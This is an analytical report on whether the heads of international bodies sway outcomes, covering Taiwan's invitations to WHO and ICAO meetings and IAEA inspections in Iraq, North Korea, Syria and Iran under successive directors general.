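The United States lost many of its posts over the period, largely to its old allies. These losses mattered more because the allies' votes in the General Assembly have moved away from American positions since the 1980s. Nationality is therefore an uncertain guide to what an official will want, even among friendly states.

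Reserving a post for one nationality removes the check that rival candidates from other countries would provide. By custom the president of the World Bank is an American. In 2019 Donald Trump chose David Malpass, a critic of multilateral lending. In *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) describe Malpass as lacking the usual experience. They argue that populist leaders like to send loyalists to international bodies, but that only powerful states can do so, because weak ones depend on skilled diplomats to get anything done.

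Their evidence concerns governments' ambassadors to the UN, who take instructions from home, and not the heads or staff of any secretariat. The regressions use 730 observations and two measures of qualifications, a degree from one of eleven elite universities and years of earlier work as a UN diplomat. In a country of average economic size, a populist government was 10.5 percentage points less likely than a non-populist one to send someone with an elite degree, a result only just significant at the loosest conventional threshold. In a country with an economy one standard deviation larger, the gap was 27 points, and populist governments' ambassadors also had about a year and a half less UN experience.

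All eleven universities are American or British, so the first measure partly reflects whether a diplomat studied in English. The study is best read as a warning about posts that one powerful government fills alone. Installing an unqualified loyalist is much harder at the IAEA, which requires a two-thirds majority, or at the ITU, where all member states vote, because other governments would have to vote for the person too.

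### Decisions the studies do not measure

None of this research measures what technical regimes produce, so it doesn't show whether inspectors are more lenient toward the director general's home country, whether WHO heads are slower to declare an emergency in their own country, or whether aviation and telecommunications standards favour the head's compatriots. The study of the twenty-five agencies leaves open whether extra staff give a country any influence over policy.

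The gap is partly due to a shortage of data. Lee, Jackson and Lipscy (2025), in *Glass Ceilings, Glass Walls, and Glass Cliffs*, recorded the nationality and gender of 2,030 heads of 400 organizations between 1966 and 2019, but they tested hypotheses about gender. Even with better records, a statistical test of inspections or emergencies would have few cases to compare. The IAEA has had six directors general, and most states that give its inspectors serious trouble have never supplied one. Staff numbers are easy to study because they change every year in every agency, but they are at best indirect evidence of how an agency handles a hazard.

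### Taiwan at the WHO and ICAO

Taiwan's access to meetings allows a more direct test. The UN gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and the World Health Assembly followed in 1972. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and opposes its separate participation in UN bodies. But Taiwan has its own health service and air traffic control, so shutting it out affects the regimes. *The limits of global health diplomacy* (Herington and Lee, 2014) reports that Taiwanese officials tried to notify the WHO directly during the SARS epidemic of 2003, but Taiwan's lack of formal relations with the organization delayed the official notifications and blocked direct technical help. Former officials interviewed for the paper still thought Taiwan had coped fairly well.

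If the head's nationality determines Taiwan's access, Taiwan should have less access under Chinese heads than under others. If Beijing's policy determines it, access should depend on Beijing's relations with the party governing in Taipei, whoever the head is. The Kuomintang under President Ma Ying-jeou accepted that there is one China but left open which government represents it. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which leans towards independence, does not accept this formula.

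The table shows who headed each body and who governed Taiwan when invitations were due.

| Meetings | Head of the body | Government in Taipei | Taiwan invited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 1997–2000 | Hiroshi Nakajima (Japan), then Gro Harlem Brundtland (Norway) | Kuomintang | No |
| WHO, 2001–2006 | Brundtland, then Lee Jong-wook (South Korea) | DPP | No |
| WHO, 2007–2008 | Margaret Chan (China) | DPP | No |
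| WHO, 2009–2016 | Chan | Kuomintang | Yes, every year |
| WHO, 2017 | Chan | DPP | No |
| WHO, 2018–2026 | Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus (Ethiopia) | DPP | No |
| ICAO, 2010 | President Roberto Kobeh González (Mexico), Secretary General Raymond Benjamin (France) | Kuomintang | No |
| ICAO, 2013 | Kobeh and Benjamin | Kuomintang | Yes, as the President's guest |
| ICAO, 2016 | President Olumuyiwa Benard Aliu (Nigeria), Secretary General Fang Liu (China) | DPP | No |
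| ICAO, 2025 | President Salvatore Sciacchitano (Italy), Secretary General Juan Carlos Salazar (Colombia) | DPP | Not by six days before the opening |

The head's nationality does not explain this record well. Margaret Chan, a former Hong Kong official whom China had nominated, issued all eight of the WHO's invitations to Taiwan. She withheld one in 2017, a year after the DPP returned to power, and Tedros, an Ethiopian, has withheld one every year since. The most restrictive arrangement dates from 2005, under Lee Jong-wook, a South Korean, when the WHO's secretariat signed a memorandum with China that limited its contacts with Taiwanese officials to those Beijing approved. Herington and Lee report that Taiwanese representatives attended only 21 of about a thousand technical meetings between 2005 and 2008.

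ICAO's record supports the same conclusion. Kobeh did not invite Taiwan in 2010 but did in 2013, with the same party governing in Taipei. Shan (2013), in *Taiwan invited to ICAO meet as guest*, reported that Taiwan's civil aviation chief would attend under the name Chinese Taipei. The difference was Beijing's position. According to Asia Times, ICAO later explained that China had asked for the 2013 invitation and that no such arrangement existed for 2016. Taiwan's government said it had approached China that August and China had flatly refused.

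WHO officials were nearly as open about why Taiwan was no longer invited. In 2017 one of them, Timothy Armstrong, told reporters that every invitation since 2009 had depended on a "cross-strait understanding" that was now missing, Rappler reported. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) quoted China's delegate as saying the "political foundation" for Taiwan's attendance no longer existed. The timing of the last invitation also fits this explanation. It reached Taipei days before President Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP took office in May 2016, and it was the first to mention the "one China" principle, according to the Taipei Times (2019).

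The WHO refused Taiwan before 2000 and ICAO did in 2010, both while the Kuomintang governed, so a Kuomintang government was not enough by itself to win a seat. Herington and Lee think that Taiwan's long campaign, led partly by doctors, and fear of a flu pandemic also helped bring about the 2009 invitation. Without them, better relations with Beijing might not have produced a seat. Herington and Lee interviewed nine people, none from the Chinese side and only one a serving official in Taipei, so their account of Beijing's thinking is largely inference.

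Critics nevertheless blame Fang Liu, the Chinese Secretary General of ICAO from August 2015 to 2021. Members of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) wrote to ICAO that cooperation with Taiwan had been "severely diminished" under her. But they were still asking for Taiwan to be invited four years after she left, when ICAO had an Italian Council President and a Colombian Secretary General. The Council President had invited Taiwan in 2013, so Kramer (2016), in *Taiwan regrets that it has not been invited to the ICAO Assembly*, blamed the lack of an invitation in 2016 on Aliu, the Nigerian who held that post in 2016. We can't separate Liu's influence from Beijing's using ICAO's record in 2016 alone, because the DPP had just come to power in Taiwan, but we can using the years after she left, when Taiwan was still not invited.

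The head's nationality may have had more effect on smaller matters. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that ICAO's monthly traffic bulletin began to list Taipei's main airport under "CN" instead of "TW" in July 2015, when the Council had appointed Liu but she had not yet taken office. In 2016 an ICAO official with the surname Liu refused to accredit a Taiwanese reporter for the Assembly, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Taiwanese journalists barred from UN aviation agency assembly* (2016), but the name is common and nothing identifies the official as the Secretary General. At the WHO, Taiwan protested in 2011 and 2012 when the secretariat said it would change the delegation's title to "Taiwan, province of China". This is the strongest of these examples because it happened under Chan and while Taiwan's relations with Beijing were good, but no one has shown that she ordered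 it.

Together with the staffing figures, this suggests that nationality matters more when few governments are watching. Appointments and labels attract little attention, and a head can skew them without a vote. China cares a great deal about Taiwan's status and makes its views clear to every head, so it has little need for a Chinese one. Health Policy Watch quoted Gian Luca Burci, a former chief lawyer of the WHO, as saying that the WHO is probably the only UN organization with any contacts with Taiwan. Heads of many nationalities have kept the other UN organizations closed to Taiwan.

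Sources disagree on whether a bolder director-general could have acted differently. Chen (2020), in *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly*, argues that the Assembly's rules still let the director-general invite observers without a vote, as Chan did for eight years. In her view, only Beijing's policy changed, and Tedros chose to endorse it. Steven Solomon, a WHO lawyer, responded to demands to invite Taiwan in 2020 by saying that directors-general invite observers only when member states clearly support it and that members were now divided, The Hill reported.

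Chen is more persuasive about the text, since Chan never put her invitations before the Assembly. But Solomon's account of the politics is accurate. In 2018 member states voted to keep Taiwan's participation off the Assembly's agenda, as Devex reported, and many governments that accept the health case for including Taiwan won't argue for it in a formal meeting. Beijing also works to keep it that way. *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」？* (胡, September 2026) describes a Taiwanese magazine's account of what appear to be internal Chinese diplomatic papers, according to which Beijing began lobbying friendly governments weeks before that year's Assembly. No one has confirmed that the papers are genuine.

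The rules therefore seem to allow a director-general to invite Taiwan over China's objection. A majority of members would probably also oppose the invitation, and neither Chan nor Tedros has tried it.

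## Inspections in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA for about ten years, almost all of them while Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, was Director General. In 1993 Blix confronted North Korea less than a year after inspections began there. He led the agency under the same rules in both cases, so comparing them helps separate his influence from that of the circumstances. His successor, Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt, faced a different test in 2003, when the United States was arguing for an invasion of Iraq.

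### From declaration to Security Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state signs an agreement with the agency, reports its material and describes the plants that hold it. Inspectors check this initial report and then make routine visits, normally to points in each plant that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance. They compare the plant's records with their own measurements, samples and camera footage.

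Many mismatches turn out to be errors, and the state always gets a chance to explain. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes the next steps in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Inspectors report a mismatch to the Director General if it involves enough material for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

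Under the standard agreement, the Director General can request a special inspection when the IAEA considers its information "not adequate" for its task. The inspection may cover places the state never declared, but the state has to consent to the extra access, and the IAEA cannot force its way in. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the state refuses again, the Board can report it to the Security Council.

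Inspectors, lawyers and policy staff jointly draft the Director General's reports to the Board. They can call a breach "non-compliance" or use a milder phrase and leave the judgment to the Board.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had declared three facilities at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and inspectors visited them twice a year. Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium and experimenting with uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site, and Iraq was building larger plants elsewhere. The agency discovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

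Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, blame both the rules and the way the agency applied them. Inspectors had no routine access to undeclared buildings, even those next door to declared ones. A state could secretly build a nuclear plant without breaking any rule until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. Within these limits, the agency concentrated on checking that declared material was still in place and paid little attention to whether a state had declared everything.

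One weakness in the Iraq inspections came from the secretariat, which set the frequency of visits by the amount of material in each reactor, although Iraq's two reactors together held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. During the war Iraq planned to seize this fuel just after an inspection and make a single weapon. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counting the two reactors' material together would have required at least four visits a year. The agency could then have detected such a seizure within three months instead of six, though it might still have missed the undeclared sites.

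Blix already had the right to request special inspections in the 1980s, but he had no evidence about where to send inspectors. Governments that had such evidence did not share it. In the year before the war, some were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases of parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but they gave the IAEA no locations. The agency did not welcome intelligence either. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* quotes Leslie Thorne, a veteran British inspector, as saying that if he had hinted at having an intelligence source eighteen months earlier, "my neck would have been wrung".

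This reluctance had a long history. An Arms Control Association review of *Inspectors for Peace*, Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, describes how developing states at first saw safeguards as a way for the great powers to keep nuclear technology from them. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, five years after its founding. It also had a mandate to promote nuclear energy, and according to RJISSF, a scholarly forum, Roehrlich's main argument is that this promotional work helped the agency succeed. That work also depended on good relations with the governments the agency inspected. Findlay's *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* examines how the agency's organizational culture may have contributed to the failure in Iraq.

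Fischer, a former senior IAEA official, thinks it too harsh to say that the agency failed its first real test, because Blix, his staff and the Board responded quickly once they knew. But their quick response does not excuse the ten years before the discovery. A more inquisitive head could have asked governments for intelligence sooner. It is doubtful that they would have supplied it, and Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about a suspect site would have been enough to justify a special inspection.

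After the war the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice. Blix set up an Action Team that reported directly to him instead of through the safeguards department. In June 1991 Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out of several sites, but the team saw lorries carrying off enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi officials held another team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents they had found. By September 1994 the agency had made 634 visits to 151 sites and pieced together most of the programme. It could do so because Iraq, having lost the war, had accepted terms that no ordinary safeguards agreement contains.

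In July 1991, the month the Board first found a state in breach of its safeguards agreement, Blix told its members that to find hidden programmes elsewhere, the agency would need intelligence about suspect sites, an unequivocal right to visit them at short notice, and the support of the Security Council. The Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections but said it expected them to be infrequent. In January 1992 the Council's president declared on its members' behalf that they would take "appropriate measures" if the IAEA reported a violation, but the Council never made this a binding commitment.

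### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, almost five years late. Its initial report in May listed a small reactor and a "radiochemical laboratory". Blix visited that month. The laboratory was a nearly finished reprocessing plant. Such plants dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, which leaves radioactive waste. North Korea said it had used the plant only once, in 1990, to extract less than 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

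The inspectors' samples contradicted this. The plutonium and the waste should have come from the same fuel, but their compositions did not match. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch indicated that there was both undeclared plutonium and waste the inspectors had not seen. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had run the plant several times. It could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and a bomb requires only a few kilograms.

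Waste is the best evidence of plutonium extraction because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while extracting one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. US satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores near the plant. Agency officials had visited one in September 1992, when the North Koreans told them that the building had a single storey. They saw some military equipment inside but nothing nuclear. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. At the other site, workers had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

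Blix first tried to get access informally. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December 1992, he asked North Korea's atomic energy minister for a visit under an earlier invitation, which he thought would be easier to accept and less dramatic than a special inspection. The minister did not refuse, but North Korea did not give permission. In January Blix sent senior officials to Pyongyang, where the North Koreans said the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of third-party information. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never before demanded a special inspection of places a state had not declared.

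Later that month the Board met in closed session to see the pictures, which left the members "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues. On 25 February it declared access essential and urgent, without a vote. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) shows that Blix had to report back within one month, not the three months Fischer gives.

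North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during a joint American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT. It said it would not reconsider until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA's secretariat returned to "independence and impartiality". Blix answered that the safeguards agreement still applied during the three-month notice period, and warned that he would have to report non-compliance if North Korea kept refusing inspections. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

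On 11 May the Council only invited North Korea to meet its obligations, by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The United States then persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it took effect. In 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor's fuel in a way that made it almost impossible to work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported Blix's warning to the UN that May that the agency might soon lose the chance to do so. The Board cut off technical aid in June, and North Korea left the IAEA.

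The United States and North Korea ended the crisis with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two modern power reactors. The agreement put off full inspection, including access to the two waste sites, for at least five years, and the agency never got the samples Blix had asked for. The agreement broke down in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

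Blix led the agency with the same legal powers in 1988 and 1993, so his personality can't explain why he acted against North Korea but not against Iraq. By 1993 he had American pictures, better methods of analysis and a Board that had just been embarrassed over Iraq. But it was still his decision to act on intelligence from a government hostile to North Korea, which exposed the agency to accusations of bias, and to make a formal demand when he could have gone on negotiating. A more timid head might have waited longer, though the Board's agreement without a vote suggests that governments would eventually have pressed for the same step. No head could have decided what the Security Council would do after North Korea refused.

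### The Additional Protocol

The two cases led Blix's secretariat to propose broader powers for ordinary inspections. The Board approved some measures in 1995, including the collection of dust and other environmental samples, which can reveal concealed nuclear work. Others needed new legal authority. The secretariat submitted a draft in 1996, governments negotiated over it for most of a year, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

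A state that accepts the protocol must tell the agency about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and about related research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. It must also report its exports of specialized nuclear equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site. They can also ask for access elsewhere in the country to resolve a question or an inconsistency, without first accusing the state of hiding something. Under these rules, inspectors could have entered the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

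The protocol is voluntary, and negotiators narrowed its scope. Some European governments feared that it would expose their companies' commercial secrets. The final text leaves out equipment imports and ordinary industrial goods that can also serve a weapons programme. Rosenthal and colleagues call American leadership "essential" to the outcome and Blix's consistent engagement a necessary support. The US Department of Energy funded their study, so it may overstate the American role, but it is hard to see how the protocol could have passed without the largest nuclear powers.

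The protocol had an early effect in South Korea, where it came into force in February 2004. That August, while preparing its first declaration, the government admitted that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling the agency.

A similar case arose under Blix. In 1992 Romania's new government revealed that its Communist predecessor had secretly carried out small reprocessing experiments. Blix told the Board that this was non-compliance, and the Board had him report it to the Security Council "for information purposes". ElBaradei called South Korea's experiments "a matter of serious concern" but avoided the word non-compliance, and the Board did not report them. Both breaches were on a laboratory scale, and in both cases the government itself brought them to light. The different wording may have influenced the Board, but the comparison does not prove that ElBaradei's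 choice was decisive, because South Korea also had more friends on the Board than a fallen dictatorship did, and the Board was free to reach its own finding.

### ElBaradei and the case for war

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. ElBaradei's agency dealt with nuclear weapons, while Blix, by then head of a separate UN commission, dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. ElBaradei told the Security Council in February 2003 that he had found no proof of illegal nuclear activity, and he planned to bring in more inspectors and analysts, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*.

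The American case rested partly on documents that appeared to record a uranium sale by Niger to Iraq. The United States gave them to the IAEA that month, after the agency asked for evidence of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium abroad. VOA reported that the agency compared their format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic" and the claims based on them "unfounded" (quoted in Penketh, 2003, *Baradei says US reports were false*).

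He also rejected President George W. Bush's claim, made in two major speeches, that Iraq had wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The agency's experts had concluded that the tubes were for rockets, as Iraq said. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, repeated the claim to the Council later the same day, according to Democracy Now!'s *US, UK Relied on Forged Document* (2003).

ElBaradei's finding that the documents were forged was sound. Four days after he reported it, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) stated that the agency did not dispute his conclusion and that the United States had expressed doubts about the documents when it handed them over. ElBaradei therefore took little risk with the evidence, but he did take a political risk, and Washington later tried to deny him a third term.

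ElBaradei could have said only that the agency was unable to confirm the documents, which would have been true and much less damaging to the American case. Nothing in his mandate required him to speak so plainly, so the wording was his own choice. But Penketh reported that Blix also undermined American and British claims that day. Two heads of different organizations, working on different weapons, gave the Council similarly unwelcome reports, which suggests that the evidence mattered more than either man's temperament.

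The governments on the Council had made ElBaradei's report possible by sending the inspectors back and by disagreeing about the war. In 1991 the permanent members had agreed on Iraq and fully supported the inspectors. In 2003 they were divided, which gave ElBaradei an audience for his findings but no means of enforcing them. His report did not prevent the invasion, and the inspectors withdrew shortly before it began in March. American investigators later found no revived nuclear programme, confirming his findings.

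### Why special inspections remain rare

The Washington Institute counted only two attempts at a special inspection, in Romania and North Korea. Romania had requested its inspection, so Blix's demand to North Korea was the only one the agency had made against a government's wishes.

Later heads avoided special inspections, as the case of Syria shows. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that was thought to be a reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, when they found uranium particles, but refused them access to other sites. ElBaradei kept asking for cooperation. In May 2011 his successor, Yukiya Amano, reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month the Board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council. Heinonen's account, published by UNIDIR, mentions no request for a special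 inspection under either man, although the Board had grounds for suspicion.

The example of North Korea probably discouraged later Directors General from demanding special inspections. The demand there set off a crisis that ended with inspectors shut out of the sites they wanted to see, and diplomats came to regard special inspections as accusations. A Director General also needs persuasive evidence before demanding one, and the agency usually depends on governments for evidence about hidden sites. If the state refuses, the matter goes to the Security Council, which may be divided.

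A state's refusal of an inspection can still help the agency. North Korea's refusal helped the Board find it in breach without proof that it had diverted any plutonium. By the time Amano reported on Syria, the agency could reach a finding without a special inspection, so he had less reason to risk requesting one.

The Additional Protocol has made special inspections less necessary in the countries that accept it, since inspectors can routinely ask to see undeclared places. Syria had not accepted it, and UNIDIR notes that none of the eight states whose breaches reached the Board had a protocol in force at the time of the breach. In a country without one, a special inspection is still the main legal way into an undeclared site, and it requires a Director General willing to provoke a confrontation that only governments can resolve.

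## Inspections in Iran under three directors general

Iran has had the same safeguards agreement since 1974. Three directors general have applied it to a programme that many governments suspected of hiding weapons work: ElBaradei until 2009, Amano until his death in 2019 and Rafael Grossi since then. No other case comes as close to a controlled comparison of an organization's heads, although the evidence grew and governments joined and left the Board. The inspectors' rights also varied, because Iran applied the Additional Protocol only from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

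### ElBaradei and the word "non-compliance"

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. ElBaradei visited the plant in February 2003, and in June he reported that Iran had "failed to meet its obligations" by not declaring all its nuclear material, what it had done with the material or where it had kept it. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports* reprints his list of failures, which starts with uranium that Iran imported in 1991. NTI's *Iran and the IAEA* records that in November he told the Board of "a deliberate counter effort, that spanned many years", to conceal work on the whole nuclear fuel cycle. He also wrote in that month's report that the agency had so far found no evidence linking the hidden work to weapons, and American officials attacked him for it.

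The Board passed a resolution that month without a vote. It deplored Iran's breaches but did not call them non-compliance, the term in the Statute that triggers a report to the Security Council. PBS (2003) quoted Iran's foreign ministry as calling the resolution proof of transparency, and the American ambassador, Kenneth Brill, as claiming that the Board had acknowledged non-compliance. ElBaradei welcomed "a good day for peace, multilateralism and non-proliferation", in a statement reprinted in Iran Watch's *Outcome of the Board of Governors' Consideration of the Implementation of Safeguards* (2003).

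Critics accuse ElBaradei of softening his findings to keep Iran away from the Security Council. One such critique, *Does the IAEA Have the Authority and Capacity* in Scoop, argues that the secretariat had all the facts about the hidden enrichment programme but for years said only that Iran was "in breach", which obliged nobody to act. Some allied officials also wanted him replaced. John Carlson, Australia's chief safeguards official, gave American diplomats a paper opposing a third term for him, according to a leaked cable described in Arms Control Wonk's *The Case Against ElBaradei* (2011).

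The charge against ElBaradei has some force, because he did not use the word non-compliance about Iran, although Blix had used it about Romania's much smaller experiments. But ElBaradei had reported the facts to the Board, which could have found Iran non-compliant at any meeting. Britain, France and Germany did not want such a finding in 2003, because they had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and were trying to keep the matter at the agency in Vienna. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) also attributes the delay to divisions caused by the invasion of Iraq, and notes that non-compliance has no established definition. Findlay, in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found that none of the agency's cases had followed the process in the Statute.

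Iran resumed uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, in August 2005, and the European talks collapsed. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. On 4 February 2006 it voted by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. ElBaradei had also been Director General in 2003, and the Board's finding rested largely on failures he had reported that year. The change in European policy therefore explains the timing much better than his reports do.

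ElBaradei's critics have a stronger case over the evidence he did not publish. In 2005 the United States gave the IAEA documents, said to come from an Iranian laptop, that appeared to show work on explosives and on fitting a nuclear warhead to a missile. Iran called them forgeries. ElBaradei's officials showed some of the material to the Board in February 2008, and by 2009 his staff had drafted a longer assessment that he kept out of his reports. When the press found out, he called the allegation that he had withheld information from the Board "politically motivated and totally baseless".

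Mohamed ElBaradei had reason to be careful. The governments that supplied the documents would not let the agency give Iran copies of many of them, so Iran had difficulty answering, and the agency had exposed the Niger letters as forgeries only a few years earlier. Still, he could have published the assessment along with its caveats, as his successor, Yukiya Amano, did.

### Amano and the 2011 annex

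Amano took office in December 2009. His first report on Iran, two months later, raised concerns about possible "past or current" secret work on a nuclear payload for a missile. In November 2011 he published a long annex on what the agency called the possible military dimensions of Iran's programme. It drew on the laptop documents, information from more than ten governments and the agency's own inquiries. Amano judged this information credible overall. He concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had run a structured programme of work relevant to a nuclear explosive device, and that some of the work might be continuing. The Board voted 32 to 2, with one abstention, to express "deep and increasing concern". Two weeks later, European ministers cited the report when they tightened sanctions.

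The annex is the best evidence in the Iran file that the person in charge made a difference. The agency already had much of the material under ElBaradei, the Director General decided whether to publish it, and Western governments had wanted it published in 2009 just as they did in 2011. Commentary's *Finally, an IAEA Report That Pulls No Punches* also credited ElBaradei's departure for another blunt report on Iran. New evidence also helped, since the world had learned in September 2009 of a second hidden enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, and Iran had refused for three years to discuss the documents. Nothing ElBaradei said or did suggests that he would have published the material if he had stayed, though he might have.

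The charge that Amano leaned towards Washington rests mainly on American diplomatic cables from 2009 that WikiLeaks released the next year. According to one, he told the American ambassador in Vienna that October that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's alleged weapons work. In an earlier cable, American diplomats welcomed how closely his priorities matched their own and saw the months before he took office as a chance to shape his thinking.

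The cables are good evidence of what Amano wanted the Americans to believe, but his actions in office are a better test of his independence. He had won the post by a single abstention with Western support, and he had reason to reassure his most important backer. In the same conversation he said he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent.

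Up to 2015 his record fits the charge fairly well. He published the annex while the Obama administration was assembling sanctions, and he completed the inquiry when it wanted an agreement. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The six powers that negotiated with it promised to bring the weapons file to the Board for closing by 15 December. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, considered the deal the agency's greatest challenge yet in reporting non-compliance.

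The inquiry got limited access. Iran had let ElBaradei's inspectors into parts of Parchin, a military complex, twice in 2005. From early 2012 Amano asked to see a building there that the agency suspected of housing a chamber for explosive tests. Iran refused for more than three years, while satellite pictures showed demolition and earth-moving around the building. In September 2015 Iranian technicians took samples there themselves while the agency monitored them, and Amano then visited the building.

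His final assessment, on 2 December, repeated that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. It said that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and certain technical skills, and that the agency had no credible signs of any such work after 2009. The Board closed its consideration of the matter without a vote. Diplomats had set the dates, and six powers would have opposed a Director General who wanted to keep the matter open.

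Amano's conduct from 2018 on does not fit the charge well. After President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal that May, Amano kept reporting that Iran was fulfilling its commitments, which weakened the American case for new sanctions. He also declined to take at face value an archive of Iranian weapons documents that Israel had seized, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused the agency of failing to act on it. In 2019 inspectors did visit Turquzabad, a warehouse in Tehran that Netanyahu had named, and found particles of processed uranium. The IAEA (2025) later listed these among the findings that Iran had not explained.

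### Grossi and the report of May 2025

Grossi inherited these questions. Early in 2020 he asked to inspect two more undeclared places, Varamin and a site near Marivan, and Iran refused until the Board backed him in June. Inspectors visited both later that year and found uranium particles, which Iran suggested were the result of sabotage. The agency dropped its questions about a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, in 2022. It dropped those about Marivan in 2023, after accepting as "possible" Iran's explanation that a foreign-run mine had caused the contamination, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. The questions about Turquzabad and Varamin remained open.

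In November 2024 Grossi went to Tehran and reached an understanding on Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Days later the Board passed a resolution critical of Iran, sponsored by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, and the understanding collapsed. The resolution asked Grossi for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of past and present issues by the spring of 2025. The resulting report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), records this request in its opening.

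Grossi delivered the report on 31 May 2025. He concluded that Iran had run "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s and had not declared nuclear material it used there. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) lists the new findings. The agency assessed that Iran had made neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb, at Lavisan-Shian. It also assessed that Iran had tested full-scale explosive systems for a bomb, without bomb-grade uranium, four times near Marivan in 2003, and that it later kept material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad.

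In its formal reply, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), Iran accused Grossi of reopening matters that it said the Board had settled in 2015, and argued that the new claims came from fabricated Israeli documents. It also complained that nine of the report's twenty-two pages concern four sites, although the agency had no questions left about two of them. Soldier of the Pen (2025), a blog whose author describes himself as a long-standing member of the safeguards staff, rejects Iran's accusation of bias but says that some of its points "ring true".

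The accusation that Grossi relied only on Israel is weak, because the agency's own inspectors collected the uranium particles after the file was closed. His report covered the four sites because the Board had asked about past issues as well as present ones. Albright and his colleagues complain instead that Grossi left out much of what the agency knew, including about fifteen other sites and Fordow's origins in the weapons programme. The criticism that the report emphasised old work is fairer. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found the case that Iran had broken its obligations compelling, but noted that Grossi's report tied some of the sites to activities before 2003.

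On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3. Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. Press TV (2025), the Iranian state broadcaster, says that Western and Israeli pressure produced the resolution and that the attackers then used it as a justification.

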